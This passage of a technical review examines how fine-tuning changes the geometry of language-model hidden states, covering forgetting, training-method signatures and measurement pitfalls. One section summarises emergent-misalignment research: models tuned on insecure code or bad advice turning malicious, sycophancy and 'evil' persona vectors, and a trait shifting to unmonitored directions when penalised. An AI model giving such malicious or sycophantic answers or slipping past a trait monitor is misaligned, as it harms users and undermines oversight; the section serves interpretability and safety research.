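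This measure is zero if both models write the same distribution of texts, however much their hidden states differ. The result is a reason to be cautious about explaining forgetting by how much a model's wording changes. The experiment did not test whether the angles predict forgetting, and it used one small model with one run per method.

*RL's Razor* compares changes inside the network with changes in its output. Its main experiment used a small image network that had learned to recognise digits and clothing. Further training taught it only to tell even digits from odd ones, and forgetting was measured as the loss of accuracy on clothing. For each measure of change, the table lists the share of the variation in forgetting that a quadratic curve explained.

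| Measure of change | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| KL divergence from the original model on the new task | 96% |
| Change in hidden activations, Euclidean distance | 55% |
| Change in hidden activations, sum of absolute differences | 52% |
| Change in weights, sum of absolute differences | 34% |

The KL divergence here is the average of ln(*p*_old/*p*_new) over outputs drawn from the original model, so it grows when the new model makes formerly likely outputs unlikely. Forgetting followed one curve for both supervised and reinforcement learning when plotted against this divergence, but separate curves when plotted against the change in activations. The same activation change therefore went with different amounts of forgetting under the two methods. These activation measures are distances, which reflect changes in both length and angle, so a cosine might predict forgetting better or worse.

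In language models, the KL divergence explained 71% of the variation. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker correlation of 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets, which corresponds to 27% of the variation. The KL divergence, the best available predictor, therefore works much less well outside the toy network, and no geometric measure has outperformed it yet.

### Whether a method has a recognisable signature

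Reinforcement learning tends to change a model less than SFT does, and this is the most consistent difference between the methods. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, report minimal drift in the hidden features of RLVR models. But SFT can also produce smaller changes if it includes a penalty on KL divergence. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026), SFT with this penalty shifted the directions of concepts such as stereotypes in the hidden states less than ordinary SFT did, but more than RLVR did.

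Self-distillation, which uses the model's own predictions to keep it close to its earlier behaviour, has a similar effect. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), ordinary SFT lowered the same-token cosine for the names of people and things outside the training data to about 0.89, an angle of 27 degrees. Self-distillation kept the cosine near 0.95, or 18 degrees.

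*RL's Razor* reports that SFT on answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning produced a model that learned and forgot about as much as the original. For the digit task, the paper also calculates the correct answers that required the smallest KL divergence, and SFT on those caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The difference in forgetting therefore seems to depend more on which answers a model learns than on the training algorithm.

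Zhu and colleagues compared published models and found that SFT left 0.6–19% of the stored weights unchanged, while RLVR left 36–92%. The order of the training stages can't explain this gap, because it also appears when both methods start directly from Qwen3-8B-Base. But the apparent sparsity depends on numerical precision, since the models store weights in a 16-bit format that rounds away very small changes. Most of it disappeared when Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, and *RL's Razor* reports that training in a 32-bit format removed it without affecting performance. Zhu and colleagues still find a pattern in which weights receive the larger updates, but this is not a pattern in the hidden states.

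Nobody has yet shown that the angles between hidden states, or related measures such as effective rank, can identify which method trained a model. The best candidate for such a signature is the pattern in Tülu, where effective rank rose under SFT and DPO and fell under RLVR. This is easy to test. Researchers could run SFT, DPO and RLVR separately from the same checkpoint and on the same prompts, with several seeds and learning rates, and compare models that reach equal accuracy. If the same trends appeared, the method itself would be the likely cause. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) starts reinforcement learning from the SFT model, so, as in Tülu, the effect of the method can't be separated from the effect of the training order.

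## Case studies: single directions that carry a behaviour learned in fine-tuning

The averages in the previous sections combine every way in which hidden states move, so they can't isolate the movement that changes a model's behaviour. Some researchers instead start with a behaviour, look for a direction in the hidden states associated with it, then add or remove that direction and check whether the behaviour changes.

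### How to compute and test a behaviour direction

The usual method takes texts that show the behaviour and texts that don't, and subtracts their mean hidden states at one layer:

*v* = mean(*h* with the behaviour) − mean(*h* without it)

Suppose two harmful answers have the states (9, 2) and (11, 0), and two harmless ones have (9, 0) and (11, −2). The means are (10, 1) and (10, −1), so their difference *v* is (0, 2), and the unit vector *v̂* is (0, 1). The large first coordinate cancels because both means share it.

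Adding *v* to the harmless states gives (9, 2) and (11, 0), exactly the harmful ones. Researchers call this steering. To remove the direction, they subtract each state's component along it:

*h* − (*h* · *v̂*)*v̂*

Both groups then consist of (9, 0) and (11, 0), so no later layer could tell them apart.

If fine-tuning moves a state from (10, −1) to (10, 0.5), the state covers three quarters of the distance from the harmless mean to the harmful one. The cosine between the old and new states is still 0.99, so an average angle would not show this shift.

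In a real model, *v* contains everything that differs between the two sets of texts. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, warn that their direction may also encode content or style. The mean can also summarise the individual differences poorly. For example, (1, 2) and (1, −2) average to (1, 0), which has a cosine of only 0.45 with each. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering works less well when the individual differences disagree in this way. Across 50 behaviours, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between the effect of steering and the size of the gap between the means.

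### A shared direction for bad advice

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code and found that it then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by fine-tuning smaller open models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations for extreme sports.

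Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) then computed a misalignment direction in several of these models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) summarises their results. The cosines between the models' directions were above 0.8 in all but four layers. The researchers also tested whether the direction causes misaligned answers, which average angles can't show. Removing the layer-24 direction at every layer lowered one model's rate of misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%, and removing it at layer 24 alone lowered the rate to 4%. Removing the same direction from two models trained on other data eliminated 78% and 90% of their misaligned answers.

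However, all these models started from the same weights, and their training data had the same format of questions and advice. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, varied the format and found much less agreement:

| Original model | Training data of the two fine-tuned versions | Average cosine between directions |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice; financial advice | 0.77 |
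| Olmo 3.1 32B | Financial advice; insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice; insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice; unpopular aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice; the same advice rewritten as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice; aesthetic preferences rewritten as code | −0.12 |

Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical-advice version of Olmo made it more misaligned. The two directions are nearly perpendicular, so removing the code direction leaves the medical direction almost intact, and the cosine between them doesn't explain the result. Perhaps the code direction overlaps with something that restrains harmful answers in the medical model. Either way, there seems to be a common direction for bad advice, but not for misalignment in general.

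The movement along such a direction can be very small. In Haseeb and Tahir's three fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B, the cosine between the prompt's last hidden state and the misalignment direction rose by only 0.07 to 0.09 at layer 23. A state that began perpendicular to the direction would turn 4 or 5 degrees. Haseeb and Tahir picked the five attention heads in each model that pushed the state most in this direction, and replaced their outputs with those from the original model. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 51% to 13% after financial training, from 42% to 11% after sports training and from 39% to 23% after medical training. Doing the same to random heads in the same layers changed the rate much less. The test used only nine questions, but it suggests that a turn of a few degrees can reflect a large change in behaviour.

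### The abrupt turn in a rank-one adapter

A LoRA adapter of rank one adds a multiple of a single vector, *B*, to a layer's output. Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained such an adapter on bad advice and reported that its vector turned abruptly during training, with a spike in the gradient, as the model became misaligned. They measured the turn by comparing the vector at step *t* with its values five steps earlier and later:

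cos(*B*ₜ₊₅ − *B*ₜ, *B*ₜ₋₅ − *B*ₜ)

The result is −1 if the vector moves in a straight line, 0 if it makes a right-angled turn and +1 if it reverses.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-14B and risky financial advice. The measure spiked near step 200, but they found no connection with the rate of misaligned answers. The only clear spike in the gradient was also near step 200, and they consider it spurious. This isn't a clean failure to replicate, because the spike in the measure came from a rank-one adapter, while the gradients and misalignment rates came from a rank-32 adapter.

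Even a clear spike would be hard to interpret. Suppose each five-step movement consists of a steady part of length *s* and an unrelated random part of length *n*. The measure is then about −*s*²/(*s*² + *n*²), which is −0.9 if the steady part is three times as long as the random part, and −0.1 if it is a third as long. So the curve rises whenever the steady part shrinks, even if its direction stays the same.

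The adapter's vector also differs from the misalignment direction, which carries the behaviour. According to Nadaf's summary of Soligo and colleagues' experiment, the cosine between the two was 0.04, and removing the misalignment direction from the adapter's update lowered the rate of misaligned answers only from 17% to 13%. Later layers must therefore turn the adapter's output into the misalignment direction.

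### Random directions as a control

Removing any direction might disturb a model enough to change its answers. To rule this out, Nadaf compared behaviour directions with random ones in Qwen2.5-14B. The behaviour directions came from the original model, before any harmful training. That model processed the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful, so the wording of the answers could not cause the difference between the two runs.

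| Intervention | Behaviour directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Remove throughout fine-tuning on bad advice | 0.0% misaligned answers | 27.5% |
| Remove only after fine-tuning | 36% fewer misaligned answers | about 2% more |
| Add to the original model | up to 45.4% misaligned answers | none |

Without any intervention, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. The directions therefore matter, and they existed before the model learned the behaviour. But removing them during training also stopped the model from learning to give bad advice in the training domain, so Nadaf can't say whether the intervention blocked misalignment or the ability to play any bad character. The random directions may also have held much less of the hidden states' variance, which would make removing them less disruptive.

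A stricter control is to steer with random directions drawn from those that fine-tuning changed most. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) did this with SAE features in three models. Steering with 50 random features from the 200 that had shifted most produced misaligned answers at most 0.2% of the time on average, compared with 2.2–4.6% for features chosen by their meaning. So most of the directions that move in fine-tuning do little to cause this behaviour, which is a serious problem for any explanation based on the total amount of movement.

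More than one direction can matter, however. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) used an SAE with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o before and after training on bad advice. The researchers steered the model with the 1,000 features whose activity had grown most and kept the ten that affected misalignment most strongly. A "toxic persona" feature had the strongest effect, but all ten could increase misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the fine-tuned ones. In artificial tasks, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that a single direction could easily induce misalignment but only partly reverse it. This agrees with Nadaf's finding that removing a direction after training eliminated only about a third of the misaligned answers.

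The misalignment direction may also explain a side effect of fine-tuning more than how the model learns the task. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open models on insecure code, and only two became misaligned with both random seeds. Across all runs that became misaligned, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared.

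### Persona vectors

*Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) applies the same method to character traits such as evil and sycophancy (agreeing with the user whether or not the user is right). The model answers questions under one prompt that elicits the trait and another that suppresses it. A judge model discards answers that don't fit their prompt. The persona vector is the difference between the mean hidden states for the two sets of remaining answers.

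For a fine-tuned model, one can then calculate how far the mean state has moved along the vector:

movement = (mean state after − mean state before) · *v̂*

Chen and colleagues found that this movement predicted how strongly the fine-tuned model expressed the trait. They also used projections onto the vectors to flag training examples likely to strengthen a trait. The movement has a sign and relates to a particular behaviour, unlike an average cosine.

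Nadaf lists several limits that Chen and colleagues report in their own work. Negative traits tended to move together, so movement along the "evil" vector may not be specific to evil. When they used projections to monitor answers under different prompts, much of the correlation came from differences between types of prompt. When they penalised movement along a vector during training, the model came to represent the trait along other directions, so a trait could grow without much movement along the vector researchers are watching.

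A persona vector can also change direction without losing its effect. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted working vectors from OLMo-3 7B after 0.22% of its pretraining. The earliest vectors had a cosine of about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, an angle of about 73 degrees, but still steered the finished chat model.

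In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning on risky financial advice raised the misalignment rate of Llama-3.3-70B from 0% to 40.7%. Steering with an honesty vector from the original model lowered it to 21–24%. The paper concludes that fine-tuning had not rotated the honesty direction, but the old vector could work even after a considerable rotation. The cosine between the old and new honesty vectors would be better evidence.

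### Predicting where the behaviour spreads

In theory, a training step on one text affects the model's output on another more when the two texts' hidden states have a larger inner product, provided the error signals agree. Li, Dai and colleagues found a related pattern in emergent misalignment. Before fine-tuning each model, they measured the cosine between the last hidden state of each of 822 test prompts and the mean hidden state of the training prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the original models' answers.

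They averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and chose the layer with the best correlation, so predictions for a single prompt would be much less accurate. For the advice datasets, but not for insecure code, the closest prompts also tended to be open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that fine-tuning moved the last hidden states of training and test prompts in more similar directions when the states had overlapped more beforehand. Together, these results are fairly good evidence that angles before training affect where a learned behaviour will appear.

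### Readable traces of narrow fine-tuning

Narrow fine-tuning can move the hidden states of unrelated text in a direction that reveals the training topic. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 web texts through 33 fine-tuned models and the models they came from. At a middle layer, they subtracted the original model's states from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences across the texts for each of the first five tokens.

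To interpret an average difference, the researchers inserted it into the model's hidden states while the model processed another prompt, and recorded which tokens it then predicted. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the top tokens included "Culinary". For a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers, they included "cat" and "kitty". An AI agent that had these results and could ask each model five questions identified the broad purpose of the training in 91% of cases. An agent that could ask 50 questions but didn't have the results did so in 39%.

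CKA and the centred effective rank would not detect this shift, because it is common to many texts. To test whether it matters, Minder and colleagues replaced each state's component along this direction with the original model's value. Predictions of the fine-tuning texts got worse in all three models they tested, and predictions of ordinary web text improved in two. As a control, they repeated the test with directions taken from differences between the hidden states of random tokens, rather than purely random vectors, which later layers may hardly respond to. Replacing the components along these control directions had almost no effect in most cases.

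Minder and colleagues suspect that the shift is a form of overfitting. If every training text is about baking, a constant push towards baking lowers the loss. Adding just one web text for every ten training texts weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agents on average identified no more than the broad topic. Two of the three models still learned the false facts fairly well from mixed data, which suggests that much of the shift wasn't needed to learn them. The third, Llama 3.2 1B, learned them less well.

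They therefore warn that narrowly tuned models may be poor stand-ins for models given ordinary, more varied fine-tuning. Chat training, for example, left little or no readable trace. Six of their 33 models were emergent-misalignment models from Turner, Soligo and colleagues, so the warning also applies to the studies of misalignment directions. A single strong direction may be typical of fine-tuning on uniform data but much less typical of fine-tuning in general.

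## Controlled comparisons: do the measures track performance or training settings?

Training settings such as batch size can affect both a model's geometry and its performance, so the two can be correlated even if neither affects the other. To test for this, Kulkarni and colleagues trained 108 small language models with known differences in settings and compared them.

### What changes the effective rank

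The models come in six sizes, from 4 to 75 million parameters, not counting the embeddings. Each size has a base setting: 8 billion training tokens, 32 texts per batch, a weight decay of 0.1 and a learning rate that falls to 1% of its peak. The other models each differ from the base in one setting, except that models trained on more tokens also have larger batches. The main measure is the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, as a percentage of its maximum.

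| Change in the settings | Effective rank | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | Higher | Better at first, then worse |
| Stronger weight decay | Higher | Worse in the smallest models, often better in larger ones |
| Higher learning rate | Nearly the same | Better in small models, worse in larger ones |
| Learning rate ends at 10% of its peak, not 0–1% | Higher | Worse |
| More tokens, with larger batches | Higher | Better |

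The best models often had a high effective rank, but so did many poor ones. Effective rank varied from 40% to 80% among the 28-million-parameter models with a loss near 5, and from 10% to 80% among the 4-million-parameter models with a loss around 6.5.

Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that frequent tokens dominate the updates in small batches and push the rows of the matrix in similar directions. The number of updates may also matter. All models in the batch-size series were trained on 8 billion tokens, so those with 512 texts per batch received a sixteenth as many updates as those with 32. Random starting weights have a high effective rank, and the large-batch models may have stayed closer to them.

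For all 108 models together, several measures were correlated with the loss on held-out text, but hardly at all after controlling for the training settings:

| Measure | Rank correlation with loss | After controlling for settings |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank of the unembedding matrix | −0.70 | −0.13 |
| Average cosine between its rows | 0.60 | −0.17 |
| Effective rank of last-layer hidden states | 0.77 | −0.12 |
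| Average cosine between last-layer hidden states | 0.39 | −0.03 |

None of the correlations in the last column is statistically significant, but this doesn't prove that geometry has no effect. Models of the same size differ only in their settings, so controlling for the settings removes most of the variation in rank along with the variation in loss. If a larger batch improved a model by raising its rank, this analysis would hide the effect. The analysis does show that knowing the rank helps very little in predicting the loss when the settings are already known.

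The result may also depend on model size. After controlling for training settings, the correlation between rank and loss was still −0.48 and statistically significant in the 75-million-parameter group, but it was between −0.26 and 0.02 in the smaller groups. Each group has only 18 models, and these seem to cover just 14 different settings because the base setting appears in all five series of the published design. Nobody has run the same experiment with models of several billion parameters.

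The hidden states of the last layer varied much less than the unembedding matrix. For example, their effective rank and average cosine hardly changed with batch size. When Kulkarni and colleagues fine-tuned the models on mathematical web text, those with a higher average cosine beforehand tended to reach a lower loss. The link was weak, with a correlation of −0.33 after controlling for settings, and adding the cosine to a prediction from model size, compute and tokens explained only about one percentage point more of the variation. The effective rank of the unembedding matrix didn't reliably predict the loss after fine-tuning or how much the models forgot.

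### From finished models to checkpoints

These results are compatible with claims about what happens during a single training run. Suppose the effective rank falls from 80% to 70% in one run and from 50% to 40% in another run with smaller batches, while the loss falls from 6 to 4 in both. Lower rank goes with lower loss within each run, but the finished models have the same loss even though their ranks differ by 30 percentage points. The three pretraining phases that Li and colleagues described and the weak correlations among finished models could therefore both be real.

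In the compression phase, the rank of the hidden states falls while the learning rate declines. One explanation is that the decline causes the compression, and the 108 models can help to test this. If the explanation is right, models whose learning rate fell further should end with a lower rank. This was true of the unembedding matrix, but the last-layer hidden states of those models had a higher rank. This is some evidence against the explanation, although the models are small and Li and colleagues calculate the rank differently. It also shows that a result about the unembedding matrix doesn't necessarily hold for hidden states.

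Small Pythia models get worse towards the end of pretraining, and earlier papers attributed this to the low rank of the models' unembedding matrices. In Pythia-14M, the loss rose as the rank dropped sharply. Kulkarni and colleagues tested this explanation directly by training an OLMo model with the same configuration, except that its attention and MLP blocks run one after the other instead of in parallel. Its rank did not collapse and its loss did not rise. Another version, trained on 8 billion tokens with small batches, ended with a much lower rank, but its loss didn't rise either.

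A low rank is therefore not enough to make a model deteriorate. But the low-rank OLMo model was trained on fewer tokens, so a decline might not have had time to appear. Its rank also fell gradually, while Pythia's fell abruptly, so a sudden drop could still be a warning sign. When the researchers stored the finished weights at lower precision, however, the smallest models with the lowest ranks lost the most performance.

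### Intrinsic dimension

Even a carefully controlled comparison can mislead if the measure doesn't capture what its name suggests. Intrinsic dimension is an example. A common estimator, TwoNN, uses the distances *T*₁ and *T*₂ from each state to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours:

dimension ≈ 1 / (average of ln(*T*₂/*T*₁))

In a high-dimensional cloud, neighbours tend to be almost equally far away, so the ratio is close to 1 and the estimate is large.

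Schulte and Rügamer prove that the true dimension cannot increase from one layer to the next if each layer stretches distances by at most some fixed factor, as nearly all layers do. For example, such a layer can't turn a line into a filled square. Yet estimates of the dimension rise in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, and in many image networks. A language model has only countably many possible input texts, so their hidden states are separate points and have a true dimension of zero at every layer. The same must hold at every checkpoint, so the rise and fall of intrinsic dimension reported during pretraining cannot be a change in the true dimension.

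Schulte and Rügamer trace the rising estimates to growing distances. If the two nearest neighbours are at distances of 1 and 1.2, the estimate is 5.5. Adding 5 to both distances raises it to 30. Hidden states do get longer and move apart, while the average cosine between them stays about the same. The estimates also closely follow the entropy of the eigenvalues, the quantity behind effective rank.

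The proof is about infinitely small neighbourhoods, but the estimators use distances between actual states. A crumpled sheet of paper is two-dimensional up close but looks three-dimensional from further away, and it may be useful to know how crumpled it is. So the estimates can still describe how widely the states spread, but they aren't independent evidence when a paper also reports effective rank.

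### Cosines that depend on arbitrary scaling

The angles can also change while all of a model's predictions stay the same. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) show this in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* for simple recommendation models, which give each user and each item a vector and predict a user's interest from the inner product of the two. For example, two items with the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0. Multiplying the first coordinate of every item by 3 and dividing the first coordinate of every user by 3 leaves all inner products between users and items unchanged, but the two items become (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine rises to 0.8.

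The penalty that keeps the numbers small determines whether training settles on one scaling. With a penalty on the predictions as a whole, every scaling is equally good, and in some models one scaling makes the vectors of any two different items perpendicular. With separate penalties on users and items, similar to weight decay, the cosines are unique. Steck and colleagues point out that unique cosines aren't necessarily the right measure of similarity.

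They prove this only for linear models, but the weights in the last step of many language models can also change without affecting the predictions. For example, tripling one of the learned factors in the final normalisation and dividing the corresponding column of the unembedding matrix by 3 leaves every prediction unchanged, but it changes the angles between the matrix's rows and usually its effective rank. Weight decay influences which of these equivalent versions training reaches, which may partly explain why it affected the effective rank so much in the 108 models.

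The residual stream allows less freedom to rescale individual coordinates, because stretching one would also change the length by which the normalisation divides the state. Angles between residual-stream states are therefore less arbitrary, though a few rogue dimensions can still dominate them.

### CKA for unrelated networks

CKA can be high even for networks that have nothing in common. If the hidden states have many dimensions, unrelated examples are nearly perpendicular, so both networks' tables of inner products have large values on the diagonal and almost nothing elsewhere. For *n* examples with purely random states in *d* dimensions, CKA is roughly

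*d* / (*d* + *n*)

With 4,096 dimensions, this gives 0.98 for 100 examples and 0.29 for 10,000. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proves that for a fixed number of examples, greater width pushes CKA towards 1 whatever the true similarity. The remedy is to shuffle the examples in one network, so that they no longer match those in the other, and compare the original CKA with the values after shuffling.

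Real hidden states don't use all their dimensions equally. If they filled only 100 of the 4,096 dimensions, the baseline for 100 examples would be 0.5 instead of 0.98. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) makes the baseline depend on the effective dimension, not the width. It compared BLOOMZ language models of several sizes with image models and found that CKA at the last layer still rose with language model size after subtracting the shuffled baseline. Similarity between networks can therefore remain after this correction, but a training method that changes the effective rank will also change the baseline.

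A few examples can also dominate CKA. In the simplest case, each hidden state is a single number, and CKA is the squared correlation between the two networks' values. Suppose 100 examples have unrelated values with a variance of 1, and one more example has the value 30 in both networks. That example alone raises CKA from about 0 to 0.8. A token with massive activations could have the same effect. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari et al., 2023) shows that one can often change CKA a great deal with little effect on what the models do. A low CKA between two checkpoints is therefore weak evidence that their behaviour differs.

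### Distance against direction

Hidden states also change from one token to the next while a model writes an answer. In *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, Furuya and Tanimura (2026) tested whether these changes predict if the answer will be correct. They computed the distance and the cosine between the hidden states of each pair of neighbouring tokens.

The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5. GSM8K contains school mathematics, MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and GPQA contains difficult science questions.

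| Model | GSM8K, distance | GSM8K, cosine | MATH-500, distance | MATH-500, cosine | GPQA, distance | GPQA, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.47 |

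The top three are reasoning models, which write out a long line of thought before they answer. In these models, distance usually scored higher than the cosine. Furuya and Tanimura conclude that the information lies mainly in the size of the movement rather than its direction. The cosine mostly did better for gpt-oss-20b on GPQA and for the two models without reasoning training.

Much of this contrast comes from the choice of sign. A larger turn means a lower cosine, so an AUROC of 0.17 for the cosine is an AUROC of 0.83 for the angle. On GSM8K, the angle therefore predicts correct answers in Qwen3-4B as well as distance does. Distance does modestly better in that model on MATH-500 (0.69 against 0.64) and GPQA (0.64 against 0.57). The two measures overlap, since distance depends partly on the angle. The results show that correct answers involve larger movements in some models and smaller ones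 in others, but they are weak evidence that direction is uninformative.

Answer length in tokens predicted correctness about as well as either measure. Treating shorter answers as more likely to be correct gave an AUROC of 0.83 for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K. When Furuya and Tanimura compared answers of similar length from the same model on MATH-500, a version of the distance measure that emphasises the layers with the largest changes still predicted correctness.

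They also fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on worked solutions to a set of mathematics problems. On those problems, the weighted distance fell steadily while accuracy rose slightly. On GPQA, the weighted distance also fell, but accuracy fell too.

### A null model for cosines

A null model shows what cosine to expect without the effect of interest. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (Basavaraj and Kumar, 2026) builds one for attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention block. A head computes a value vector for every token, and its output at each token is a weighted average of the value vectors of that token and the earlier ones. In GPT-2, the average cosine between a head's output and the current token's value vector is 0.48, which seems to suggest that heads mostly pass on information about the current token.

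But if all value vectors share a common direction, the output will resemble any of them. Basavaraj and Kumar therefore measured the cosine between the output and the value vector of a random earlier token in the same text. In GPT-2 this background was 0.30, so only 0.18 of the original 0.48 was specific to the current token. In nine models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, the background made up 48–63% of the cosine. The raw cosine generally fell as models got larger, but the excess over the background showed no consistent trend. From the raw cosine alone, one might have concluded that heads in larger models depend less on the current token.

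The null cosine isn't purely background, because the earlier token's value vector is part of the average that forms the output. Each earlier token tends to have a larger weight in a short text, which may explain why the null cosine was higher in short texts. In GPT-2, the specific share was 24% with 64 tokens and 41% with 1,024, although the raw cosine barely changed. A specific share therefore means little unless the paper also gives the length of the texts.

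The same idea works for hidden states before and after fine-tuning. The background is the cosine between one token's old state and a different token's new state. If all states have similar lengths and an unchanged shared component, the similarity of the token-specific parts is

(same-token cosine − background cosine) / (1 − background cosine)

The measured background replaces the shares assumed in the earlier calculation for Gemma, in which a cosine of 0.96 could mean a turn of anywhere from 16 to 78 degrees.

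A cosine well above its background doesn't show that the model uses the similarity. Basavaraj and Kumar removed the part of each head's output that lay along the current token's value vector and measured how much the loss changed. Across heads, the rank correlation between the cosine and this change was 0.46 in GPT-2 but only −0.03 to 0.19 in four Pythia models. Noise explains some of the weak correlations. When they measured the change in loss separately on two halves of the texts, the two sets of results for individual heads correlated at 0.80 in GPT-2 but only 0.42 in Pythia-160M. But in Pythia-2.8B the measurements were fairly reliable (0.63), and the correlation with the cosine was still zero.

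### Controls for claims about angles

These problems suggest some checks for any study that links angles to learning:

- Compare each cosine with a background value from the same model and layer, using texts of the same length and tokens of similar frequency. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022), the cosine between two uses of a word with the same meaning fell by about 0.01 with each doubling of the word's frequency. A word a thousand times as common would have a cosine about 0.1 lower.
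- Repeat the analysis without tokens that have massive activations, and report changes in length separately from changes in angle. For CKA, also report the value after shuffling the examples.
- Measure on two separate sets of texts and train with several random seeds, to see how large a difference arises by chance.
- When comparing training methods or data, keep the batch size, weight decay, learning-rate schedule and number of updates the same, or vary them deliberately to see how much of the difference they explain.
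- Test a direction against others that disturb the model equally. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compares each steering direction with random directions of the same length and with directions computed after randomly swapping the labels of the examples. In a stricter test, it adjusts the strength of the random directions until they change the model's predictions on unrelated prompts about as much as the real one does.

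## Interventions on data: choosing training examples by their angles

If the angles between a prompt's hidden states predict how much a model learns from it, choosing prompts by those angles should speed up learning. Wang and colleagues built a reinforcement learning method called GAIN-RL on this idea and presented it at NeurIPS 2025. Choosing the training data is an intervention, so the results are better evidence than a correlation among finished models. But prompts with different angles also differ in length, topic and difficulty, and any of these could make a model learn faster.

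### Three patterns in angle concentration

GAIN-RL uses the two concentration scores introduced earlier, *C*_intra for angles within the question and *C*_inter for angles between the question and the fixed opening of the prompt. Wang and colleagues describe how these angles vary across layers, over training and between questions.

In the first layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the angles mostly reflect the input embeddings. In later layers, tokens from the same segment (system prompt, worked examples or question) point in increasingly similar directions. The segments then move closer together, and concentration is highest in the final layers. The pattern looked the same for an easy, a medium and a hard question.

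Attention sinks could cause this. Suppose the sink token has the value vector (1, 0) and another token has (0, 1). If the second token puts half its attention on the sink and half on itself, its output is (0.5, 0.5), which is 45 degrees from the sink's value vector instead of 90.

Wang and colleagues also argue that tokens at smaller angles attend to each other more, so they treat *C*_inter as a sign of how well the model follows instructions. Their derivation assumes that the query matrix times the transposed key matrix is roughly a multiple of the identity matrix, which they support with plots from another model, LLaVA-1.5-7B. This assumption cannot hold for a single attention head in that model, because each head's queries and keys have 128 dimensions. The product therefore has a rank of at most 128, while the identity matrix for the model's hidden states has a rank of 4,096.

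Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on GSM8K, a school mathematics dataset, and recomputed both scores for every question after each epoch. Both scores rose overall, but *C*_intra fell first. They suggest that the model first learns to follow the instructions and then to focus on the question. A growing shared component would also raise both scores, but it would do so for any text, so repeating the measurement on text unrelated to mathematics would help distinguish the two explanations. The learning rate was ten times as high as in their main experiments.

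**Between questions.** They scored 1,000 GSM8K questions with the untrained model and then tracked its answers during training. The model learned the most concentrated questions first. By epoch 100 it answered nearly all of these correctly but still got the least concentrated ones wrong.

Their main explanation is that concentrated questions produce larger gradients. As explained in the theory section, this follows only if the error signals at different tokens point in broadly similar directions. None of their figures plots gradient size against concentration, so this step remains untested.

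A second explanation is that tokens whose hidden states point in similar directions tend to activate the same neurons in the MLP blocks. A neuron gets almost no gradient from tokens that leave it inactive, so these shared neurons receive gradients from more tokens. But those gradients can cancel too, so gradients from more tokens don't necessarily add up to a larger total.

### How GAIN-RL chooses questions

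GAIN-RL can work with several reinforcement learning algorithms, but most of the experiments use GRPO. For each question, GRPO samples a group of answers from the model, eight in the main experiments, and gives each answer a reward, typically 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Each answer then gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

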